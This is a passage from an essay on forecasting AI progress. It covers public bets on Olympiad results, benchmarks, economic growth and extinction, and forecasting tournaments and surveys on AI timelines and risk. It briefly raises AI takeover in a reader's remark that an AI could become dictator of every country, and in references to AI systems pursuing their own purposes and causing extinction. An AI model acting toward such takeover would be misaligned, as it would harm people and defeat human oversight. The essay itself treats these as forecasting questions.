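| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | No correct answer |

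An Olympiad normally has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. The 2025 contest had five problems rated 25 or below for difficulty and one rated 50. Since 2000, only one other year had five problems rated 25 or below, and only two other problems were rated 50. AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 in 2024, and in May 2025 a Google model had solved one rated 30 from the US national contest. Five of the 2025 problems were therefore within AI's known reach and one was far beyond it, with none in between to show where the limit was.

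Epoch AI called its argument from difficulty ratings and earlier AI results an "outside" view, and its close reading of the proofs an "inside" view. Both led to the same conclusion. The five solved problems could mostly be solved by doing the obvious thing, while the sixth required creativity, abstraction and a long argument together. The advance was in reliability, because each model produced five complete proofs with no logical gaps in a single submission, in a form that no computer could check automatically.

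This argument is persuasive, but it compares July 2025 with the spring of 2025. Yudkowsky and Christiano made their forecasts in 2021, when a medal seemed unlikely to almost everyone they consulted, so most of the surprise relative to those forecasts came before the exam. Traders who gave the medal 45 percent beforehand learned about 1.2 bits from the result, while someone still at Christiano's 8 percent would have learned 3.6. The easy exam also supports part of Christiano's reasoning, because he had always expected a gold medal to depend on a favorable set of problems.

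### Forty-two points

A year later, at the 2026 Olympiad in Shanghai, AI systems solved the hardest problem too. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that a model from RedNote, a Chinese social media company, solved all six problems and scored 42 out of 42. It was the lightest of the three models in its family. Huawei's system also got a perfect score. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) adds that only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks. Deedy Das, an American investor, gave the same problems to four other systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and all four scored 42.

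| Olympiad | Leading AI systems | Problems solved | Points | Hardest problem by Christiano's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Google DeepMind | 4 | 28 | Not solved |
| 2025 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | 5 | 35 | Not solved |
| 2026 | RedNote, Huawei | 6 | 42 | Solved |

Christiano's 4 percent forecast for the hardest problem was right, but only by one contest. He had based it on the idea that ad hoc combinatorics would stay very hard for machines, which was true through 2025 but stopped being true within a year, as AI progress in general sped up. This fits Yudkowsky's 2021 warning that people who say something won't happen for years are usually right until shortly before it does. He doubted that anyone could reliably rule things out more than about two years ahead. Christiano had answered that it depends on how long and steady the trend is, but this field had hardly any trend to go by.

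The scores now seem to form a straight line. They rise by exactly seven points a year, the value of one problem, and someone looking back could call that smooth progress. In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky complained that people can always find a straight line afterward, since by then they know which graph to use. Nobody drew this line in 2021, and it can't be extended now because 42 is the maximum score.

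## Bets on benchmarks, economic growth and catastrophe

Christiano and Yudkowsky wanted to bet on takeoff but had to settle for a bet on a mathematics contest. In April 2022, two months after Christiano published their terms, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who both later worked at Epoch AI, offered a bet more directly about when dangerous AI would arrive. A LessWrong user had just claimed a better than 30 percent chance that AI would reach "extremely dangerous levels of capability" within three to seven years, and had urged the leaders of effective altruism to sound the alarm. Barnett and Besiroglu thought that probability was far too high.

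In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu listed seven achievements and offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of them would happen by a given deadline. They offered even odds for January 1, 2026. For January 1, 2030, anyone taking the other side would have to risk three dollars to win one.

| Achievement | Barnett's later verdict on his own forecast | Happened by January 1, 2026? |
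|---|---|---|
| Over 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | Guessing already scores 25%, and the trend pointed past 90% within a few years | Yes |
| A training run using over 10³⁰ operations, or computing worth $1 billion at cloud prices | The trend pointed to an easy loss | Unclear |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems need only routine steps | Yes |
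| Over 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming test | Wrong programs could pass the test | Yes |
| Gold at the Math Olympiad, on Christiano's terms | Christiano may have exaggerated the difficulty | Yes |
| A robot that reliably washes and puts away dishes at close to human speed | Still thought he was right | No |
| A self-driving Tesla that makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Hadn't realized how ordinary that is for a human driver | No |

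Two people accepted. Tomás B. bet $500 against $500 on the 2026 version, and Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 version.

Readers pointed out that the offer didn't really contradict the post. An even bet is worth taking only if you think you have more than a 50 percent chance of winning, and the 2030 version required more than 75 percent. Someone who gave dangerous AI a 30 percent chance could sensibly refuse both. Barnett answered that his seven items fell well short of AGI, so anyone who gave AGI 30 percent should give them a much higher probability. That's true, but whether the bets were worth taking depended on how much higher. Barnett expected to lose the 2030 bet, and took it because at those odds he needed only a 25 percent chance of winning to break even.

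### How they lost

In June 2022, Google's Minerva model scored about 50 percent on MATH. The previous best, 6.9 percent, had come from a version of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Barnett then downloaded the problems and read them properly for the first time, and found that many were simple enough for an ordinary calculator program. Until then he had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH, including its creators', and on the samples they chose to show. He lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to 50 percent for 2026 and 25 percent for 2030.

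Barnett conceded on March 16, 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded that December. Barnett didn't have to concede so soon, because the terms required 80 percent in each of MMLU's 57 subjects, and he doubted that GPT-4 had reached that in every subject despite averaging 86.4 percent. He conceded anyway because he thought that he would probably lose in the end, that any win would come from a technicality, and that if he held out, he would face years of people declaring victory early.

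On the Manifold market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, he wrote that his timelines had been too long and that he hadn't noticed he would lose on past trends unless progress slowed a lot. On the computing item, for example, his figures had the compute in the largest training runs doubling every six months, or growing 128-fold in three and a half years. At constant prices, that turns an $8 million training run into a $1 billion one. Barnett and Besiroglu had plenty of data for an outside view but went by their sense of how hard each item sounded.

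The computing item is also the one that is hard to settle. No training run came close to 10³⁰ operations, roughly three million times what GPT-3 took. The alternative criterion depends on what a run would have cost at cloud prices, and companies don't usually publish enough to work that out. This didn't affect the result, because the bet required only two achievements, and the MATH score and the Olympiad medal both counted.

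### Does losing the bet mean AGI is near?

One reader argued that if the bet tested the claim about three to seven years, and the side that doubted the claim lost with almost three years to spare, then Barnett ought to accept the claim and expect AGI between 2025 and 2029. Barnett disagreed and gave two sets of dates, depending on what people mean by AGI.

| What counts as AGI | Barnett's median before | Barnett's median after |
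|---|---|---|
| Scoring very highly on college exams | about 2030 | 2025 |
| Radically transforming the human condition | about 2070 | 2047 |

He thought that a transformation was most likely in the mid-2030s but that regulation or war could delay it for a long time, which pushed his median later.

I think Barnett was mostly right about this.

Losing the bet is evidence for short timelines only to the extent that he would have been more likely to win if timelines were long, and he had expected to lose the 2030 version even on his own long timelines. Suppose a forecaster gives dangerous AI by 2029 a 30 percent chance, and thinks two of the items have a 95 percent chance of being met if it is coming by then and a 60 percent chance if it isn't. When both are met, the forecaster's estimate should rise from 30 percent to about 40, which is a real change but still far from accepting the claim.

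People also disagreed about which items were relevant to danger. Barnett said he would be baffled if AGI were imminent while robots still couldn't wash dishes. One reader replied that an AI could become dictator of every country on earth without that skill. The original poster, who had by then retracted the post, explained that this might happen because driving and handling objects require an excellent model of the physical world from video, while an AI that improves itself mainly needs to be extremely good at writing software. On that view, the two items that survived were the least relevant. Barnett thought there was a huge gap between doing well on benchmarks and reshaping the economy, which would make those two the most relevant.

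Later evidence has partly supported each side. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (2026) describes models that had become much better at mathematics and coding but still couldn't book a flight. A senior employee of an AI company took this as a reason to expect AGI later, because it seemed to rule out one route to very rapid progress, in which skills learned on checkable problems carry over to everything else. Some insiders thus lengthened their timelines in the same year that an AI won the Olympiad medal. Opinion then swung back. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later.

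Barnett concluded that writing a good bet about timelines is "really, really hard." He had made mistakes even in the inflation clause, and readers asked why only Tesla's cars counted and whether a room-sized dish-sorting machine would qualify as a robot. In 2024 researchers reported signs that models had seen MATH problems during training, which would have disqualified their scores, but readers argued about whether the evidence showed that. Still, Barnett and Besiroglu had named conditions and a date, which the post they were answering had not, so they found out that they were wrong, and why.

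### Caplan's midterm

Barnett soon took the other side in a bet with Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University with a perfect record in public bets. ChatGPT had just earned a D on Caplan's labor economics midterm. *AI Bet!* answers the usual reply that amazing results are coming soon with a base rate, Caplan's estimate that 95 percent or more of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver. In January 2023 he bet Barnett $500 at even odds that no AI would get an A on five of his six most recent midterms by January 30, 2029.

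Three months later, GPT-4 took the midterm that ChatGPT had nearly failed. It scored 73 out of 100, which would have placed it fourth in the class, and 60 was enough for an A. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote, "Base rates have clearly failed me." He had expected a C that year, a B in three years, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. He didn't concede the bet, because he still saw a 10 to 15 percent chance of winning by luck.

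Most hyped technologies do disappoint, but that is a base rate for whether a technology lives up to its promoters' claims, and Caplan used it to predict an exam grade. An AI could get As on labor economics exams and still disappoint nearly all its investors. Yudkowsky had complained for years about people choosing convenient reference classes, and Caplan's clearly didn't fit the question. The relevant record, of how fast language models had been improving on written exams, was short but pointed in the right direction.

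A reader of Caplan's blog objected more generally that if only 5 percent of new technologies deliver, someone who goes by the base rate will always predict "no," be right 95 percent of the time, and miss every technology that changes the world until it is too obvious to ignore. Five percent can still be a reasonable starting estimate, but the forecaster has to be willing to revise it quickly. Caplan did so within three months, and called the software "the exception that proves the rule."

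### Fifteen percent in a year

Bets on economic growth avoid the argument over which benchmark matters, because the side expecting transformative AI wins only if AI's effects appear in the economy as a whole. Four such bets were open in late 2026.

| Fast-growth side | Other side | Fast-growth side wins if | Deadline | Stakes | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett | Ted Sanders | World output or energy use rises 30% above its previous peak in one year | January 2043 | $1,000 against $4,000, in stocks | 20% |
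| Barnett | Caplan | World output rises 30% above its previous peak in one year | January 2043 | $500 against $2,000, in stocks | 20% |
| Karnofsky | Caplan | World output reaches four times its 2024 level, or falls to half of it | End of 2044 | $1,000 against $5,000 | 17% |
| MacAskill, Albanie, Cohen | Moll, Ho | US output per head rises 15% above its previous peak in one year | End of 2033 | $60,000 against $240,000 | 20% |

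The last of these bets has the largest stakes and the nearest deadline. The economist Benjamin Moll proposed it on X in August 2026 and settled the terms there with the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism. The AI researcher Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen joined MacAskill's side, and Andrew Ho joined Moll's with $200,000. *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, treats the bet as a genuine disagreement. Its author would side with Moll.

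Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if real US output per head in any quarter through the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above its highest quarterly level up to one year earlier. Using the previous peak means that a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Only humans count in "per head," even if official statistics someday include AI systems in the population. Payments rise with inflation, and nobody has put money aside, so the bet relies on the bettors' reputations. If MacAskill wins, Moll will pay MacAskill's $40,000 winnings to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks.

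Moll's side has a strong base rate. US output per head has grown by about 2 percent a year for well over a century, and at that pace a 15 percent rise takes seven years. The official quarterly figures begin in 1947, and no quarter in them would qualify. Applying Laplace's rule of succession to the 78 failed years from 1948 to 2025 gives a 9 percent chance of success in the eight years from 2026 to 2033. Davidson's work on AGI suggests that even this is too high, because the rule starts from such a high probability of success.

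The annual figures go back further, to 1929, and include three years that would have won MacAskill the bet. Total output grew by 17 to 19 percent in each of 1941, 1942 and 1943, and output per head grew by more than 15 percent. Three such years out of 96 would imply about a 22 percent chance of at least one in the next eight, slightly higher than the probability implied by the odds MacAskill accepted. But all three came during the Second World War, which put people and factories left idle by the Depression back to work. Counted as a single event, they imply a chance of about 8 percent. The historical record therefore favors Moll's side unless each war year is counted separately.

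The other side argues from a mechanism for faster growth, which Barnett describes in a passage quoted in Caplan's *Explosive Growth Bet*. Barnett argues that people take decades to raise and train, while companies can manufacture computers quickly and copy software almost for free. Once AI can do people's work, the workforce can grow as fast as companies can build computers to run it, and some of the new workers can improve AI itself. Hanson had already used much the same argument to explain his forecast of faster growth.

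A standard production formula gives an estimate of how much AI labor MacAskill's side needs. If labor earns 70 percent of income, as Hanson assumed, output is proportional to the workforce raised to the power 0.7, with machines and technology held fixed. Growth of 15 percent then requires a workforce 1.15^(1/0.7) times as large, or about 22 percent larger, within a year. Supplying that much AI labor wouldn't take a superintelligence, but it would take AI that can replace a broad range of workers, not only programmers. Moll's side can doubt the formula's assumption that AI workers are as useful as people in every job.

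Caplan replied to Barnett that any great technology faces hundreds of real-world bottlenecks, in resources, distribution and above all politics. He asked how output could more than double in a year when a building permit takes a decade, and pointed out that regulation had severely limited nuclear power. The claim he had bet on is weaker, requiring growth of only 30 percent, but his argument still has force at that level. Even if an AI designs a factory in an afternoon, construction has to wait for approval. The argument is weaker if some countries don't wait, and one of Caplan's readers thought those countries would outcompete the ones that did.

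Karnofsky's bet is the most explicit about the outside view. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* states that Karnofsky's side would have lost in every earlier 20-year period in human history. Karnofsky accepted odds of 5 to 1 anyway. He expects something unprecedented but isn't sure whether it will be good or bad, so he wins if world output quadruples or halves. Caplan judges the result and has promised to count production that official statistics miss, such as whatever AI systems might build in space for their own purposes.

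None of these break-even figures translates exactly into a probability, because a dollar may be worth much less to people in a booming economy, when they are already richer. If it is worth half as much, MacAskill's side gets the equivalent of two dollars, not four, for each one it risks, and breaks even at 33 percent. Moll's side pays out only when dollars are worth less, so it can expect to gain from the bet at any probability below 33 percent. People could therefore agree on a bet with a break-even figure of 20 percent even if they all think explosive growth is more likely than that. Barnett, Caplan and Sanders reduced this problem by betting in shares, which should rise in a boom.

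Some people who believe in explosive growth still want easier terms when they bet on it. *Addressing Objections to the Intelligence Explosion*, an EA Forum post, gives about 60 percent odds to growth well above 10 percent a year, perhaps above 100 percent. A reader complained that the author would bet only on US growth reaching 10 percent in at least one of the next fifteen years. This caution could reflect a dislike of risk, but it makes the 60 percent harder to interpret.

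### Paying the pessimist first

Someone who bets that everyone will die cannot collect if they are right. Yudkowsky suggested a way around this in 2007. The person who expects to survive pays now, and the pessimist pays back a larger amount later if the world still exists. If the pessimist is right, they have had extra money to spend in the meantime. Hanson objected that the price of such a bet would mostly reveal the interest rate, which depends both on how much people want money sooner and on how likely they think repayment is. Yudkowsky added a note to his post accepting the objection.

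Yudkowsky made the bet anyway ten years later. Caplan paid him $100, and Yudkowsky owes $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by January 1, 2030 (Caplan 2017). Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the surface of the Earth then. Yudkowsky said he had recently lost two bets worth thousands of dollars, one against AlphaGo beating Lee Sedol and one against Donald Trump winning the presidency, even though superforecasters had agreed with him. Caplan kept winning his bets, so Yudkowsky wanted him to bet on the world's survival. Yudkowsky warned that the bet didn't necessarily represent a strong opinion about 2030.

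The arithmetic is easy to follow. Suppose the optimist pays A now and the pessimist repays B after T years, in constant dollars. If the world survives, this is a loan at a yearly interest rate of

R = (B/A)^(1/T) − 1

Doubling in 13 years gives 5.5 percent. Caplan therefore described his bet as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5 percent. Now let r be the real return that the money could earn elsewhere, and p the chance that nobody is left to repay. The bet breaks even when (1 − p) × B = A × (1 + r)^T. If the repayment is double, that means

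p = 1 − (1 + r)^T / 2

A pessimist gains if they think extinction is more likely than this, and an optimist gains if they think it is less likely.

| Bet | Paid now | Owed later | Years | Interest rate | Break-even p if r = 2% | Break-even p if r = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky (2017) | $100 | $200 | 13 | 5.5% | 35% | 6% |
| Grilo and Colbourn (2024) | €10,000 | €20,000 | 3.7 | 21% | 46% | 40% |
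| Caplan and Colbourn (2026) | $250 | $500 | just under 4 | at least 19% | about 46% | about 40% |

For the bet to make sense, Yudkowsky needed to believe in only a 6 percent chance of extinction at a 5 percent return, but a 35 percent chance at a 2 percent return. Hanson's point was that two people with very different fears of extinction could accept the same bet.

The shorter bets are better evidence of beliefs because less interest builds up. Grilo (2024), in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, put the risk of human extinction at one in ten million a year. He wanted more money for animal welfare charities, so he looked for someone very worried about AI to bet against. He chose Colbourn, who expected AGI within five years and thought it would then cause doom with about 90 percent probability. Grilo sent €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports, and Colbourn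 owes €20,000, adjusted for inflation, in January 2028. Grilo reckoned he would come out ahead if his chance of getting the money was at least 60 percent (the table gives the complement, 40 percent). Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, describes his own bet with Colbourn on the terms Yudkowsky had accepted. Caplan was pleased to double his money in under four years instead of thirteen.

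Readers of Grilo's post thought Colbourn had made a bad deal even if he was right about AI. They said he could have borrowed €10,000 from a bank, given it to PauseAI, and repaid perhaps €15,000. Extinction would cancel either debt, so the cheaper loan was better however likely he thought extinction was. Colbourn answered that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income, and that loans against his cryptocurrency cost about 10 percent and the rate could change. His main reason for the bet was publicity, because he wanted people to see that he was serious. He also thought money for PauseAI now was worth far more than double the amount in 2028. One commenter objected that people learn less about what bettors believe from bets made for publicity.

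The other weak point is the risk of default. A pessimist benefits from the money only by spending it instead of saving it for repayment, and may then be unable to repay if the world survives. More sincere pessimists are therefore worse credit risks, unless they also care about their reputation. Colbourn said that he did, and Grilo judged him reliable partly from information Colbourn had shared.

Caplan goes further, saying that AI pessimists would obviously borrow massively to enjoy their final years if they took their own view seriously, and that he has never met one who claimed to be doing so. That follows only for people who are nearly certain of doom and expect it soon. Someone who sees a 10 percent chance of extinction within ten years should accept about one percentage point of extra interest a year, which is less than the usual gap between what banks charge borrowers and what they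 pay savers. Pessimists might also prefer to spend their time preventing the disaster, or not want to leave their families in debt if they turn out to be wrong. Many people feared nuclear war during the Cold War and still paid into their pensions.

Interest rates allow a test that doesn't depend on any one bettor's credit. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that real interest rates should rise if investors expect either explosive growth or extinction, because people who expect to be much richer or dead soon have less reason to save. Low rates therefore mean either that transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or that markets are badly wrong, in which case anyone who sees it coming can profit by betting that rates will rise. This is closer to a real market forecast than bets of a few hundred dollars between bloggers. But a rise in rates wouldn't show whether investors expected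 a boom or a catastrophe, and government borrowing unrelated to AI can also raise rates.

A more recent proposal is for pessimists to bet on the passage of laws that would make survival more likely, such as a moratorium on new data centers. They would collect their winnings in the worlds where they expect to be alive to spend them. But they would therefore pay more for the bet than the law's chances justify, so its price would reflect their fear of extinction as well as those chances, making it an unreliable forecast of whether the law will pass.

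## How forecasters scored on AI progress

Barnett lost his bet because he had judged benchmarks by how hard they sounded, and Caplan misjudged the midterm because he used a base rate that didn't fit the question. Each forecast came from one person, so the errors may reflect that person's blind spots more than the method. Several organizations have since asked dozens or hundreds of people the same questions about AI and scored the answers. Some of those people are superforecasters, people with a record of top scores in Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments or their successors. If the habits that win such tournaments also work for AI, superforecasters should score well on these questions.

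### The persuasion tournament of 2022

Superforecasters earned the title mostly on questions that resolved within a year, as in the Good Judgment Project. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, asked about the rest of the century in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament ran from June through October and covered threats from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in those threats.

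The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process. Participants first forecast alone. They then discussed the questions in separate teams of superforecasters and specialists, and after that in mixed teams. Finally, each team read another team's arguments and could revise its forecasts. The institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

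The specialists and superforecasters remained far apart on AI after months of discussion, which suggests that their disagreement didn't come simply from one side knowing something the other didn't. The median specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent, according to figures collected by the Longterm Wiki. Nobody can score those forecasts for decades, so the institute also asked short-term questions to learn whether the people who did well on them held a particular view of the long term.

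### Four questions about AI

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the forecasts on those questions, and a summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

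| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| The actual score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The actual score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The actual score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Math Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, and the superforecasters were further off every time. The specialists' estimate for the Olympiad was close to Christiano's 8 percent, so his error was typical of people who knew the field.

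You can score the two groups as Christiano and Yudkowsky scored their bet, by dividing the probability one group gave the actual result by the probability the other gave it. The specialists did better by a factor of about 2.3 on MATH, 3.5 on MMLU, 2.2 on QuALITY and 3.7 on the Olympiad. The product of these ratios is about 65, which overstates the evidence because the four results weren't independent. The same improvement in language models produced all of them, so someone who underestimated it would have missed on all four. Together, the results favor the specialists by more than any single ratio but by much less than 65 to one.

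Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the specialists were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The superforecasters made up ground on subjects such as green technology, where almost everybody had been too hopeful:

- Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50, and the median specialist $3.50.
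- Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons in 2024. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million.

In these cases, as in AI, specialists expected more progress than superforecasters did. This made them more accurate on a technology that advanced quickly and less accurate on two that didn't. So the specialists' greater accuracy on AI may come from understanding AI better, or from a general tendency to expect a lot from their own field. It's hard to tell which from a handful of technologies.

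Two formulas, one forecasting no change and the other extending the current trend, did better than the typical individual in either group. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A formula that forecasts no change does badly wherever things move as fast as the AI benchmarks did, so its good overall score depends heavily on the mix of questions. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, the kind of gain Lewis expected from pooling opinions, but it didn't beat the extended trend.

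Members of the public who answered the same questions did much worse. The gap was roughly that between a student at the 3rd percentile and one in the middle of the class, so skill or effort did matter. But the accuracy of people's short-term forecasts, as of 2025, had almost no correlation with how worried they were about AI's long-term risks.

*When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website for a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, cites the superforecasters' 2.3 percent odds on the Olympiad medal to show that abilities that look decades away can arrive suddenly. The number is fair evidence for that point, but not for concluding that superforecasters are poor judges of technology, since their cautious forecasts on hydrogen and carbon capture were more accurate than the specialists' optimistic ones.

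More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and specialists 9 percent. If he has, the result will favor the specialists by a factor of nine, and if he hasn't, it will favor the superforecasters by a factor of less than 1.1.

### Why argument didn't close the gap

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with sharply different views on AI risk to find out why they disagreed. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together on their dispute. The institute reports that the concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 at 20 percent. The skeptics, most of them superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent.

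The participants spent many hours reading and debating. They also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would most change people's minds about the risk. Neither group changed its views much. One of the best cruxes they found was expected to narrow the gap of 20 percentage points by about one point. The journalist Dylan Matthews, in an article excerpted on the blog Ethical Psychology, argued that the disagreement can't be due to a lack of information or of exposure to the other side, because the participants had so much of both that their views would have changed more. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025), the journal version of the study, treats it as a test of how much this kind of collaboration can achieve.

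The groups started with different priors, or estimates of how likely a catastrophe was before considering the details. The skeptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived so far, so they considered extinction within a century an extraordinary claim that needed very strong evidence. The concerned group thought building machines more capable than people was dangerous on its face, so the burden of proof fell on anyone who said it would be safe. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, which the skeptics doubted were much use in forecasting. Hanson and Yudkowsky had reached a similar impasse in 2008.

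The gap between the two groups was too large for cruxes to help much. To move from 0.12 percent (odds of about 1 to 832) to 20 percent (odds of 1 to 4), a skeptic would need evidence 208 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. That is nearly eight bits, whereas the Olympiad medal provided one bit for deciding between Christiano's and Yudkowsky's views, on a question it bore on directly. A benchmark result is much weaker evidence about extinction, so even a long run of surprises in AI capability can leave both groups roughly where they began.

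The skeptics and the concerned group agreed more about the distant future. The skeptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group a 40 percent chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population, or widespread misery within the next thousand years. Their disagreement about this century is therefore partly about timing, although the thousand-year question also counts disasters that people survive.

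### What 421 people expected of 2025

Epoch AI has analyzed a survey with a shorter horizon than the three years covered by the tournament's AI questions. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked people to forecast how the year would end. Most of the 421 respondents were recruited on X and through a newsletter. About three quarters had worked or studied in AI, most of them for five years or less. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and 90 percent expected them by 2040. Three quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction.

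| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software bugs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer-security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple office tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard problems in mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
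| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasts are much better than those of 2022, though forecasting one year ahead is also much easier than forecasting three. Respondents' forecasts were too high on software bugs and public concern and too low on computer security and revenue.

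The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath came from two errors that happened to cancel out. Partway through the forecasting period, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best score from 2 percent to about 25 percent. The median forecast was about 30 percent too low before the announcement and about 10 percent too high after it. The analyst also forecast too high, expecting in May 2025 that the score would clearly pass 50 percent.

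On Cybench, some forecasters made Barnett's mistake of going by how hard the contests looked instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing scores that made their models look like hacking tools. Forecasters made a related error on whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological and similar weapons. The median forecast was 30 percent, and OpenAI did raise the rating. Many had reasoned that a model would struggle to invent a new threat, and overlooked that it could also qualify for the higher rating by giving real help to people with only basic training. They did better on the ratings for cybersecurity and for the models' ability to act autonomously, giving 60 and 65 percent to increases that did occur.

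Revenue forecasts were the furthest off. Respondents underestimated AI sales by half, even though they were more excited about AI than nearly anyone else. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was a few months out of date, and the true value at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, but this explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion from the correct starting figure. It grew 4.8-fold.

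Many forecasters also gave ranges that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the answer. Across the seven questions in the table, about 77 percent of the ranges contained it, which is close to ideal. The ranges were too narrow mainly on revenue, where 58 percent contained the answer.

Epoch AI then split the respondents by when they expected AI to outdo people at everything. On the benchmark questions, those who said 2030 or earlier had a mean score of −0.014, and those who said later had a mean of 0.059. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally good at forecasting, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 39 percent of the time.

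Forecasters who expect AGI soon don't necessarily expect faster progress on benchmarks. Epoch AI's example is Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who expects AGI to take decades. They disagree less about how scores will rise than about how much high scores matter. Respondents with short timelines did give higher forecasts for FrontierMath, but a year of benchmark results can't show whether a model with excellent scores is close to replacing a researcher.

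The comparison is also limited by the narrow range of views among respondents. Of the half who expected such machines after 2030, four in five still expected them by 2040, so the comparison is mostly between people who think the world will be transformed within five years and people who think it will take fifteen. Very few respondents would have agreed with someone like Hanson, who has put AI at least a century away.

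### Forecasts that 2026 overtook

Newer scores point more strongly to underestimation. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, compares forecasts by several groups with progress over the following 18 months. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Many of the forecasts come from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed repeatedly. Todd joined the panel in August 2025.

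| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, contest programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
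| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd chose which forecasts to check, and the company heads were making public remarks rather than answering fixed questions. He is also generous to them when he says you would have done well to assume that whatever they promised in six months would arrive in six to eighteen, since a promise that takes three times as long isn't very accurate. But the misses in the table are large, and some of the events happened before the forecast period was half over. Forecasters were right that AI wouldn't yet have a visible effect on economic growth or employment, which matters for the bets on explosive growth.

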